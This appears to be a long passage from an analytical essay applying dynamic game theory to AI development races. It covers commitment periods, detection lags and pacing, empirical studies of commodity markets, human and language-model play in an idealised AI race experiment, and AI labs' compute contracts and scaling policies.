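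Finally, real developers influence how fast safety advances. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab that can expand safety research by diverting computing power from its customers instead of from capability research. In the baseline, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could also make the threshold rise faster, pacing would give them a commercial reason to do so, because the threshold would limit how fast they could advance. But a higher threshold would let both firms go faster, so each would be tempted to free-ride on the other's efforts to raise it.

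## How long developers are committed and how fast they detect changes

In an open-loop equilibrium, developers never revise their plans, whereas in a Markov perfect equilibrium they see every change in a rival's stock as it happens and respond at once. A real developer might have contracts that fix its spending for a year or two, or need months to find out what a competitor has built. Where it falls between these extremes depends on its period of commitment, which is how long it must wait before it can revise its plan, and its detection lag, which is the time between a change in a rival's development and when the developer can observe it.

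### Committing for one year or for ten

Reinganum and Stokey (1981; final version 1985) studied the period of commitment in *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, using a model of firms that extract a resource from a shared deposit. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2012) report in *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas* that users exploit the resource efficiently if they can jointly commit to "path" strategies for the whole horizon. Users who cannot commit follow "decision rule" strategies, which depend on how much of the resource is left, and use it up faster.

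Long (2010), in *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*, describes a simple game of this kind. Suppose two users with a discount rate of 5 percent share a deposit, and a user who extracts at rate q gets a benefit of q^0.4. If both follow linear Markov strategies, each extracts at an annual rate of 25 percent of the remaining stock. If they instead commit forever to equal paths, together they extract at an annual rate of only 8.3 percent, which is the efficient rate. Long notes that non-linear Markov equilibria generally exist too.

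The cases in between can be worked out by having both users fix their plans for a set period, see how much of the resource is left, and plan again. They plan knowing how both will behave in later periods. *Present-Biased Lobbyists in Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2023) divides time in the same way. The table applies this method to the shared resource and to van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's arms race, using the earlier numbers and two countries that start with equal weapons stocks.

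| Period of commitment | Resource left after ten years | Average investment in arms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 43% | 6.67 |
| Ten years | 18% | 4.93 |
| Five years | 11% | 3.92 |
| One year | 3% | 2.03 |
| None | 0.7% | 1.46 |

Longer commitment preserves the resource but intensifies the arms race, which follows from the sign rule. If a resource user leaves more in the ground, its rival extracts more, which discourages restraint. In the arms race, building more leads the rival to build more too, which encourages restraint. Longer commitment delays the rival's reaction, which weakens both effects.

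Countries that commit for a year at a time behave much more like countries that react continuously than like countries that never revise. Within each year, their investment falls from about 2.4 to 1.7. The rival cannot respond to a weapon built in January until the following January, but it can respond to one built in December almost immediately, so the December weapon is worth less.

The order of moves within a period matters less. *Protocol Invariance and the Timing of Decisions in Dynamic Games* shows that in a broad class of games, including R&D races, the order hardly affects the Markov perfect equilibria if periods are short enough.

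The length of a commitment also affects its value to the firm that makes it. *Short-Run Commitment, Fixed Costs, and Natural Monopolies* discusses two models in which an established firm earns a profit despite the threat of entry because it can commit to the market for a short time. As that time shrinks, the value of the firm's position falls to zero.

How committed a player is can depend on the cost of changing plans rather than on a fixed expiry date. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, by Caruana and Einav, models players who can change their minds as often as they wish but pay a cost each time. A lab that can cancel a chip order for a small fee is less committed than one that would lose the full price.

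### Replanning without anticipating reactions

Frequent replanning does not by itself turn an open-loop race into a Markov perfect one. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (Varga, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that engineers use when a person and a machine share control, as in driving assistance. At each moment, the method computes an open-loop equilibrium for a limited time ahead, carries out only the first move, then starts again from the new state. The resulting behaviour depends on the current state, but it is generally not a Markov perfect equilibrium because each plan treats the other player's path as fixed. Varga and colleagues therefore adjust the length of the plans and the value placed on their final states to bring the outcome closer to a Markov perfect equilibrium.

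In the arms race, governments that revise their plans often can still invest far more than governments that anticipate each other's reactions. Suppose both governments redo their plans every day, but each plan runs forever and takes the other side's plan as given. When they have equal numbers of weapons, each invests 6.67 a year, the same as it would without revisions. If one falls behind, it raises its investment by about 0.65 for each weapon it is behind. The governments react to each other, but neither invests less to avoid provoking the other. For investment to fall to 1.46 a year, each would have to anticipate how the other will respond to its weapons.

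An AI lab that reviews its budget every quarter could make the same mistake. If it updates its estimate of a competitor's capability but assumes that its own actions won't change the competitor's roadmap, its decisions leave out the strategic term.

### The critical lag for pacing

Pacing depends on firms noticing when a rival deviates. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. The model earns profit, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival only once the firm deploys it.

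Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its first faster model comes out after a time L. The rival sees it and starts racing too, but its faster models take another L to come out. During that second period, the cheating firm's products improve at the racing speed while its rival's still improve at the pacing speed. After that, both improve at the racing speed, and the cheating firm has a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

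With the earlier numbers (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3, a hazard of 0.75 and time in decades), the value of cheating, measured from the date when the first faster model comes out, is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.25L))/2.25 + e^(−2.25L)/2.75

The first part is the payoff while the rival's products are still pacing, and the second is the payoff once both race. The rates 2.25 and 2.75 are the ones used earlier for racing against a committed pacer and for joint racing. The formula simplifies to

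B(L) = 0.444 − 0.081e^(−2.25L)

With no detection lag, cheating is worth 0.364, the payoff from joint racing. As the lag grows without limit, the value of cheating approaches 0.444, the payoff from racing against a rival that has committed to pace forever. A firm that will never be detected in time has the same incentives as one whose rival follows a fixed schedule. Pacing is worth 0.400, and B(L), the value of cheating with lag L, reaches that level when L is about 0.27 decades, or 2.7 years. With a longer lag, pacing fails because cheating is worth more.

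This is an example of the intermediate case in Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4. With a constant hazard above the threshold, the critical lag rises steeply as the danger increases:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 11 months |
| 0.75 | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 6.1 years |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Faster safety progress also makes late detection less damaging. At a hazard of 0.75, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the critical lag from 2.7 to 8.3 years, because a cheating firm gains less ground on a rival that is pacing faster.

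These lags depend on the illustrative rates and are not estimates for real companies. If the discount rate, the hazard, the growth rates and the speed of development and safety were all ten times as high, the critical lag of 2.7 years would fall to about three months.

The strategy that supports pacing in the intermediate case is to keep pacing as long as the firm has always paced and everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and otherwise to race. The threat to race is credible even though a firm cannot see its rival's internal models. Giving up a unit of capability lowers the logarithm of the firm's profit by 2 and reduces its cumulative exposure to disaster by at most 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, so racing is its best choice whatever internal models the rival has. At a hazard of 1 or more, no threat is necessary, and each firm can pace after every history. Joint racing remains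 an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, so quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models. In their model, a cheating firm gains its advantage by hiding its progress. If its rival could see internal models immediately, both firms would start racing at the same time and release their faster models together. Cheating would then be worth 0.364 however long deployment took.

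The reports would also have to be reliable. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in what the second mover observes can eliminate a first mover's advantage. If a rival is sure that a firm will choose a particular action, it will dismiss any contrary evidence as error and carry on as before, so the firm gains nothing by choosing differently. Fudenberg and Koh's model avoids this problem because its firms receive accurate information, though late.

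### Stopping for good

Firms that are pacing themselves can punish a breach by speeding up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh remove this option by assuming that a firm that stops developing can never restart. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and the danger ends only once both have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from what it has already built.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the first point at which a firm would want to stop even if its rival stayed at its current level. A firm that stops there knows that the other will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

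Suppose that a year of development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25, while the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows at 20 percent a year. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, after about 8 years. If they could agree on a date, they would stop when it reached 0.25, after 4.6 years. Perfect observation therefore prevents an endless race, but competition still leads the firms to stop more than three years later than is best for them.

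Slow detection can remove the upper bound. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground while the danger continues. In their numerical example, the hazard is constant at 1 a year, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the effects on profit are the same as above. Stopping together immediately is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18 years, and stopping alone without ever being noticed is worth 0.74 years.

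Racing until disaster is an equilibrium in this example if the average detection delay is longer than 15 years. The delay must be this long because a safe stop is worth so much more than an endless race. At a hazard of 0.6, a delay of seven years is enough. Slow detection doesn't make an endless race inevitable, because equilibria in which the firms stop still exist.

Even with faster detection, each firm would like the other to stop first, because the second to stop ends up slightly ahead. But that advantage is roughly proportional to the detection delay, while every extra day of joint racing reduces each firm's value by a fixed share, so holding out for long is not worthwhile. Once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay. In the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula limits the expected overshoot to about five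 months if the average delay is a week, and to about 15 days if it is a day. These are worst-case limits, and the actual overshoot may be much smaller.

### Waiting for the other to stop

Faster detection can do harm when firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy" type that never will. A rational firm might stop on a date when it expects a rational rival to stop too, or it might stop first and hope the rival follows.

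Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less if it ignores an agreed stopping date and keeps racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops.

Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. Even this little trust can be enough, because a joint stop is so valuable. If firms take an average of three years to detect that a rival has stopped, stopping together on an agreed date is an equilibrium. If the average delay is below about 2.3 years, waiting for confirmation that the rival has stopped becomes too tempting, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first is worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months, so between seven months and 2.3 years, even two rational firms race until disaster.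 If the chance that a rival is rational is below about 5 percent, stopping first is not worthwhile, however fast detection is.

An inspection scheme that cuts the average delay from three years to one year would therefore make matters worse in this example, although cutting it to a month would help. The problem arises because stopping is permanent. A lab that can resume development if its rival carries on risks less by pausing first.

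### Time to build

A developer may detect a change immediately and still take years to respond. *The Impact of Lead Time on Capital Investments* (Genc, 2017) cites evidence that the time between investment and production averages 13 to 86 months, depending on the industry.

*Capacity Investments in a Stochastic Dynamic Game* (Genc and Zaccour, 2013) models two firms that invest in capacity they can use only in the next period, when demand may be high or low. If the firms start with equal capacity, open-loop and Markov perfect investment are the same. When demand is high, both firms produce at full capacity, so neither can respond to the other's extra capacity by changing its output, and it is too late to build more. When demand is low, either the same is true or the extra capacity goes unused.

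The two equilibria differ if one firm starts with spare capacity. Suppose that when demand is high, the price net of production costs is 120 minus total output. The smaller firm has 24 units of capacity and the larger has 50. For each unit the smaller firm adds, the larger one sells half a unit less to support the price. If adding I units of capacity costs I²/2 and the discounted probability of high demand is 0.5, the smaller firm adds 12 units in the Markov perfect equilibrium but only 6.9 in the open-loop one.

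Genc and Zaccour contrast their results with Reynolds's model, where capacity is usable at once and Markov perfect investment is always higher than open-loop investment. They attribute the difference to the time it takes to build capacity. Genc's later comparison casts doubt on this explanation, because Markov perfect investment is higher when only one firm's capacity limit binds, with or without a lead time, and the two equilibria otherwise agree. Spare capacity therefore seems to matter more than the lead time. A lab can respond to a rival's new data centre immediately if it has idle chips, but otherwise it has to order more.

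In a longer race, a rival has time to order more data centres, so a long construction time may give the first builder little extra advantage. If the rival notices a new data centre when the foundations go in and can build just as fast, the delay before its own opens is only the time it took to notice and place the order. But if it learns of the project on opening day, it is behind by the whole construction time.

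## Evidence from industries and laboratory races

One way to find out whether real rivals are committed to a schedule or reacting to each other is to look for an unexpected change in one player's stock and check whether the other player's investment responds. After the fire in year two, a developer with an open-loop schedule ignored its rival's loss, whereas one with a Markov strategy invested more.

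The change should affect only one player directly. If two labs both order more chips after prices fall, they may be reacting to the price rather than to each other. The change also has to be a surprise, because the plans of players who never react can still rise and fall together, as the countries' plans do in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's open-loop equilibrium.

If players respond to their rivals, they are not following fixed schedules, but this does not establish Markov perfect play. They may instead be replanning without anticipating each other's reactions, which Karp and Perloff (1987), in *Dynamic Oligopoly in Rice*, call "open-loop with revision". To tell the two apart, a researcher needs data on costs and payoffs to work out what investment would return if rivals did not respond.

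### Cigarettes, rice and coffee

Advertising builds up a stock, because people remember a campaign after it ends. Roberts and Samuelson (1988), in *An Empirical Analysis of Dynamic, Non-Price Competition in an Oligopolistic Industry*, estimated production, demand and advertising choices together for US cigarette producers. A campaign this year changes the conditions under which rivals choose next year's advertising, so a firm may take their later response into account. They used this link to distinguish between models of how the firms compete.

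Roberts and Samuelson also let advertising both enlarge the market and shift market shares. A rival's advertising harms a firm if it takes the firm's customers, but helps if it brings in new smokers. The strategic term could therefore be positive or negative, so the same response by the rival could be a reason to advertise more or less.

In *Dynamic Oligopoly in the Rice Export Market*, Karp and Perloff (1989) estimated the same model twice, once with open-loop strategies and once with feedback strategies. The market looked less competitive with feedback strategies, though in general it was closer to competition than to collusion.

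Karp and Perloff explain the method in a later article, *Modèles dynamiques d'oligopole sur les marchés internationaux du riz et du café* (1994). They treat China, Pakistan and Thailand each as a single player, because a central agency controlled each country's exports. Together the three countries supplied about half of the world's exported rice. Karp and Perloff first estimate how each country's exports depend on its own and its rivals' exports in the previous period, allowing for a trend and bad weather. They then work out what degree of competition would produce those responses. Their index is −0.5 if the three countries take the price as given, 0 if each maximises its own profit as in Cournot competition, and 1 if they act as a cartel.

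For rice, the index is between −0.3 and −0.4 under both assumptions. Karp and Perloff can reject a cartel, but they cannot reject price-taking or Cournot competition. The feedback estimate is slightly higher because, as in Reynolds's model, players who anticipate each other's reactions produce more. If a researcher assumes that exporters anticipate reactions, the same observed exports imply that they otherwise compete less hard.

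However, these estimates cannot show which assumption is right, because both versions fit the same export responses, each with its own value of the index and its own cost of changing exports. Reliable data on that cost could distinguish them, but company accounts rarely list it separately, and the data would have to be very precise. In Karp and Perloff's 1987 draft, which used five exporters, the implied cost parameter was 3.30 in the open-loop version and 3.37 in the feedback version, a difference of about 2 percent. The index was 0.06 and 0.13, respectively, with standard errors of about 0.4. Differences between countries could in principle distinguish the two versions without cost data, but the equations become very hard to work with.

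The comparison also has a more basic limitation. Both versions of Karp and Perloff's model assume that exporters react, since even the open-loop exporters revise their plans after every shock. The versions differ in whether exporters anticipate one another's reactions.

Their coffee data come closer to the fire test. For the seasons from 1961–62 to 1983–84, Karp and Perloff relate the exports of Brazil and Colombia to both countries' exports a year earlier. A severe frost in the 1970s cut Brazil's exports by about 10 million bags. Colombia's exports that season were about 0.8 million bags higher than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over the whole period, though, Colombia exported about 0.19 more bags for each one-bag drop in Brazil's exports the year before. At that rate, the frost would have raised Colombia's exports by nearly 2 million bags a year later.

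This looks like a delayed reaction, but the estimate assumes that each country responds equally strongly to the other. Most exporters also belonged to international agreements that set quotas for much of the period, and those quotas may explain some of the apparent reaction.

Even with better data, it would be hard to tell from export quantities whether the two countries anticipated each other's reactions. In Karp and Perloff's simulations, Cournot competition would bring the countries' long-run exports to 67 percent of the competitive level in the open-loop version and 68 percent in the feedback version.

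Later research on industries has often assumed Markov perfect equilibrium. The survey *Dynamic Games* (2021) describes the introduction of Markov perfect equilibrium as one of the two innovations that define the history of such applications. *A Dynamic Analysis of the U.S. Cigarette Market and Antismoking Policies*, for example, solves for cigarette firms' prices and advertising as a Markov perfect equilibrium. Such a model can help predict the effects of a tax, but because it assumes this equilibrium, its estimates are not independent evidence that firms play that way.

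### People in a small AI race

Researchers set the payoffs in a laboratory race, so they do not have to estimate costs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online completed a race in pairs, each playing a company. They received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

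A player who won or tied then risked losing everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30 percent risk. Before each move, each player could see the other's progress, earnings, accumulated risk and last move.

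From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The effect of a player's lead depended on what the players had just chosen. In the fullest regression, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent if both players had just chosen Safe, but increased them by about 20 percent if the player had just chosen Unsafe.

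Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who like taking risks will tend both to lead and to keep choosing Unsafe. This pattern could hide a tendency for other players to take risks when they fall behind.

The evidence against fixed schedules is stronger, and comes mainly from how participants responded to the rival's last move. The researchers matched participants at random, so if everyone had followed a private schedule, one player's unsafe move would have done little to predict the other's next move. Instead, participants tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves. A shared habit, such as taking more risks in later rounds, might explain part of this. But when Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data with the round number included, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the rival's last move was still the best predictor of a participant's choice.

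This response does not fit Markov strategies very well either. The round number and each player's count of unsafe moves determine everything that affects the rest of the race, including progress, risk and even past earnings. If a rival has chosen Safe once and Unsafe once, the order does not change what either player can now gain. A Markov player would therefore ignore the order, but a tit-for-tat player, who copies the rival's last move, would not. The regressions control for the gap between the players but not for the total number of unsafe moves, so the estimated effect of the last move may partly reflect that total. Even so, the pattern looks more like tit-for-tat than like a rule based only on stocks.

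Participants also did not play the equilibrium that the experiment's model predicts. The model allows four strategies, which are always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival after opening with Safe or Unsafe. In equilibrium, both players always choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, and always choose Safe when it is 90 percent. Participants' choices were far from both extremes. This comparison is not a complete test of Markov perfect equilibrium, because none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead.

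The stakes and rules also limit what we can infer from the experiment about AI developers. Choosing Unsafe instead of Safe earned at most 3 pence more per round, and a race was expected to last nine rounds. Participants had no reason to weigh payoffs years away, and capability did not depreciate. A setback hurt only the player who had won or tied, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to a shared disaster or to safety work that protects their rival.

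### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves, recording 60 players for each model. To see what predicted the players' choices, they fitted a separate statistical model to each group's moves after the first round. The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, and how much of the prediction came from three of the five variables they used.

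| Player | Unsafe moves | Rival's last move | Gap in progress | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% | 40% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, chose Unsafe at a rate between those of the other two Gemini models.

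GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its next move. The rival's last move was the best predictor for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, although Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did.

The 43 percent for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. Claude Opus 5 and its copy both chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so the rival's last move mainly reflected the risk level. A fixed schedule for each risk level would have produced nearly the same data. The 44 percent for GPT-5-nano's position is also weak evidence, because the statistical model did no better than chance at telling its unsafe moves from its safe ones when both kinds of move were weighted equally.

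Self-play is therefore a poor test of whether such a predictable model reacts to its opponent. Its copy rarely does anything unexpected, so a model that would react may never have anything to react to. A better test would pair the model with an opponent that sometimes departs from its usual behaviour.

People's behaviour was also much more varied. Pham and colleagues grouped the players' first five rounds into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the human participants. All of Claude Opus 5's games and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two of these patterns.

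The models were also very sensitive to instructions. When the description of the company's executive changed from least to most willing to take risks, the tested models' rates of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's willingness to take risks in a separate task had almost no relation to their choices in the race. The figures in the table therefore describe each model under one set of instructions and may not reflect a stable strategy.

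A model can reliably follow a Markov strategy only if it keeps track of the stocks. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state only 22 percent of the time. The check did not cover the seven models in the table, and larger models may do much better.

### Testing Markov predictions directly

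The durable public good experiment by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, described earlier, is a more direct test. Participants may have built more than predicted because some were rewarding past contributions, which Markov strategies do not allow. But generosity would have the same effect, so the totals alone cannot show which explanation is right.

An experiment could measure the strategic term by letting players see their rival's progress in only half of the pairs. Those players could react to their rival and try to influence them, while players in the other pairs would have to plan without reacting. If payoffs were the same in both groups, the difference in early investment would show how much observation changed the race. Neither of the two AI race experiments provides this comparison, because all players in both could see their rival's progress.

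## Which equilibrium fits real AI developers

An open-loop model would suit real AI developers if they could not revise their plans, if they could not see their rivals' progress, or if their reactions came too late to matter. Each condition may hold for some decisions and not others. For example, a lab that cannot cancel a data centre can still postpone a training run.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which disclosed its contracts before its shares began trading in November 2026. It has commercial reasons to present its decisions favorably, so its contracts and actions deserve more weight than its explanations.

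### Can developers revise their plans?

Anthropic's contracts for computing power look much like an open-loop schedule. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), about 8 percent of its purchase and lease obligations, which are mostly for computing, fall due in the year from the end of September 2026, and about half by the end of 2030. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but it would still owe these payments if demand fell.

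But cancellation terms vary widely. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Its contract with SpaceX is much looser. According to InterCapital, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is committed to paying only about another $3.75 billion. SpaceX also develops its own AI models, so it could respond to Anthropic's progress by withdrawing the capacity.

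A modeller should treat the SpaceX contract as a three-month commitment, even though it runs for years. The length of commitment can greatly affect investment. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's arms race model, countries that committed for ten years at a time invested more than twice as much as countries that committed for one year at a time.

Strict contracts also set only a minimum, and a lab can always order more. InterCapital lists two large deals that Anthropic made in April 2026 alone, one with Amazon and one with Google and Broadcom. Cutting back is easiest before construction starts, as Microsoft did in April 2025 when it paused $1 billion of data-centre projects in Ohio.

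Most importantly, a lab that has contracted for computing power can still change what it uses that power for. Anthropic kept its long contracts when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. So the first premise is partly true of computing capacity but false of training and staffing.

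The contracts also weaken Anthropic's incentive to slow down, since it owes much of the money either way and would save little by training less. This makes Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that development is free more realistic than it first appears. A lab that does a training run mainly gives up other uses of the computers, such as serving customers.

### Can developers see each other's progress?

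Developers can try each other's public models, compare their benchmark scores and watch data centres being built, but they cannot easily see models that a rival uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh added a detection lag to their pacing model to reflect this, citing a 2026 report by METR.

The gap can last for months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes US frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A competitor that judged Anthropic only by its public models could therefore have been wrong about who was ahead. Rivals may learn of a model before its release, so the detection lag may have been shorter than four months. But a four-month lag would be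 long enough to matter if development is fast, because the critical lag for pacing was only about three months when all the rates in that example were ten times as high.

Developers also find it hard to measure how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies have given ambiguous results, and by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. Rivals can hardly respond to the exact level of danger if the developer itself doesn't know it.

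Despite this secrecy, developers still respond to what they see rather than following fixed schedules, and a company that needs revenue cannot keep its best models internal for many years. The second premise is therefore most plausible for internal progress over a few months. A modeller can account for the secrecy by letting each player respond to its rival's last known stock, or to its beliefs about the current one.

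Independent evaluators could shorten the lag before developers learn what their rivals have built. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and called this the key step for verifying any agreement on pacing. But the evaluators' role is to check safety practices and report incidents, so competitors would learn about unreleased capabilities only if the evaluators could tell them.

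### Do reactions come in time?

New infrastructure is slow to arrive. The capacity from Anthropic's April 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom, for example, is due from 2027, at least eight months later. A new order is therefore too late to answer a rival's latest model if the leading companies are only a few months apart, but it can still change a race that lasts several years.

Companies can change their product plans much faster. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. That is too little time to plan and train a large model from scratch, and OpenAI might have released GPT-5.2 then anyway. OpenAI also moved people away from work it had already planned, which is clearer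 evidence of a reaction.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. However, the British government was also asking companies for such policies before the AI Safety Summit that November, so the two companies may have been responding to the government as well as to Anthropic.

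Whether a reaction comes too late depends on how fast AI is advancing. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. If companies still take as long as before to move staff and build data centres, a rival will get further ahead before they can respond. An open-loop model would then become more accurate.

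A compulsory wait between models would give competitors and regulators time to respond, provided that they knew about the new model. Nolan reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have published rules for how they will react to each other. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

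This rule makes OpenAI's safety depend partly on its competitors' safety. A developer that would suffer from weaker safeguards at OpenAI has a reason to maintain its own safeguards. But one careless developer could lower standards elsewhere. The rule applies only when a rival releases a system, so it does not cover dangerous models that the rival uses internally.

Anthropic has moved from a rule that depended only on its own capability and safety to one that also depends on its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses, and that a board member contrasted these with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

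The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out safety recommendations for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes what the company will do in different competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
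| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards | No commitment to delay in the appendix |

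The last row is an inference from what the appendix leaves out. These commitments resemble a Markov strategy because Anthropic's actions depend on the current capability and safety of both sides. They also prepare for situations that have not occurred, which an open-loop plan would not do. Anthropic explains the change partly by the danger that one developer might pause while others carried on with weak protections. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

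The rule gives competitors mixed incentives. Anthropic has to keep up if they strengthen their safeguards, even if that means slowing down, but it is no longer committed to delay if they catch up without strong safeguards. A competitor that wanted Anthropic to slow down would therefore have a reason to invest in safety and to prove that it had.

Secrecy also has a different effect under Anthropic's commitment than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep pacing until they see that their rival has sped up. Anthropic commits to delay only when it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are safe, and it warns that "in many cases, we will not have enough information". Without that evidence, it is free to continue.

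Rivals may not be able to rely on these commitments for long. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since 24 February, an average of about five weeks apart. Some of the revisions may be minor, but a modeller should not treat the commitments as permanent.

### Do developers anticipate reactions?

Markov perfect play also requires developers to anticipate their rivals' reactions. Some of the best evidence on this is Amodei's statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This effect corresponds to the model's strategic term for a lab that provokes its rivals, and by itself it would give the lab a reason to hold back.

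Amodei also describes a reason to stay ahead. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads. In the sign table, these are the cases where a developer's capability leads its rival to build more capability and where it leads the rival to do more for safety. The two effects are opposed, and Amodei gives no measurements showing which is larger.

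Anthropic's decision to slow down alone is harder to explain as a strategy to influence rivals. In the September essay, only the commitment on evaluators was unilateral, while limits on the pace of development would require coordination between companies and governments. By November, Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run without waiting for anyone else. If its lead was three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

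Anthropic may have considered the danger high enough to justify waiting whatever its rivals did, like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is above the higher cutoff. It may also have hoped to improve its reputation, since the announcement came less than two weeks after a coalition had called the company unsafe. Its shares rose about 7 percent at the opening, according to Nolan. But rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were also circulating, so one cannot infer from the rise how investors valued the delay.

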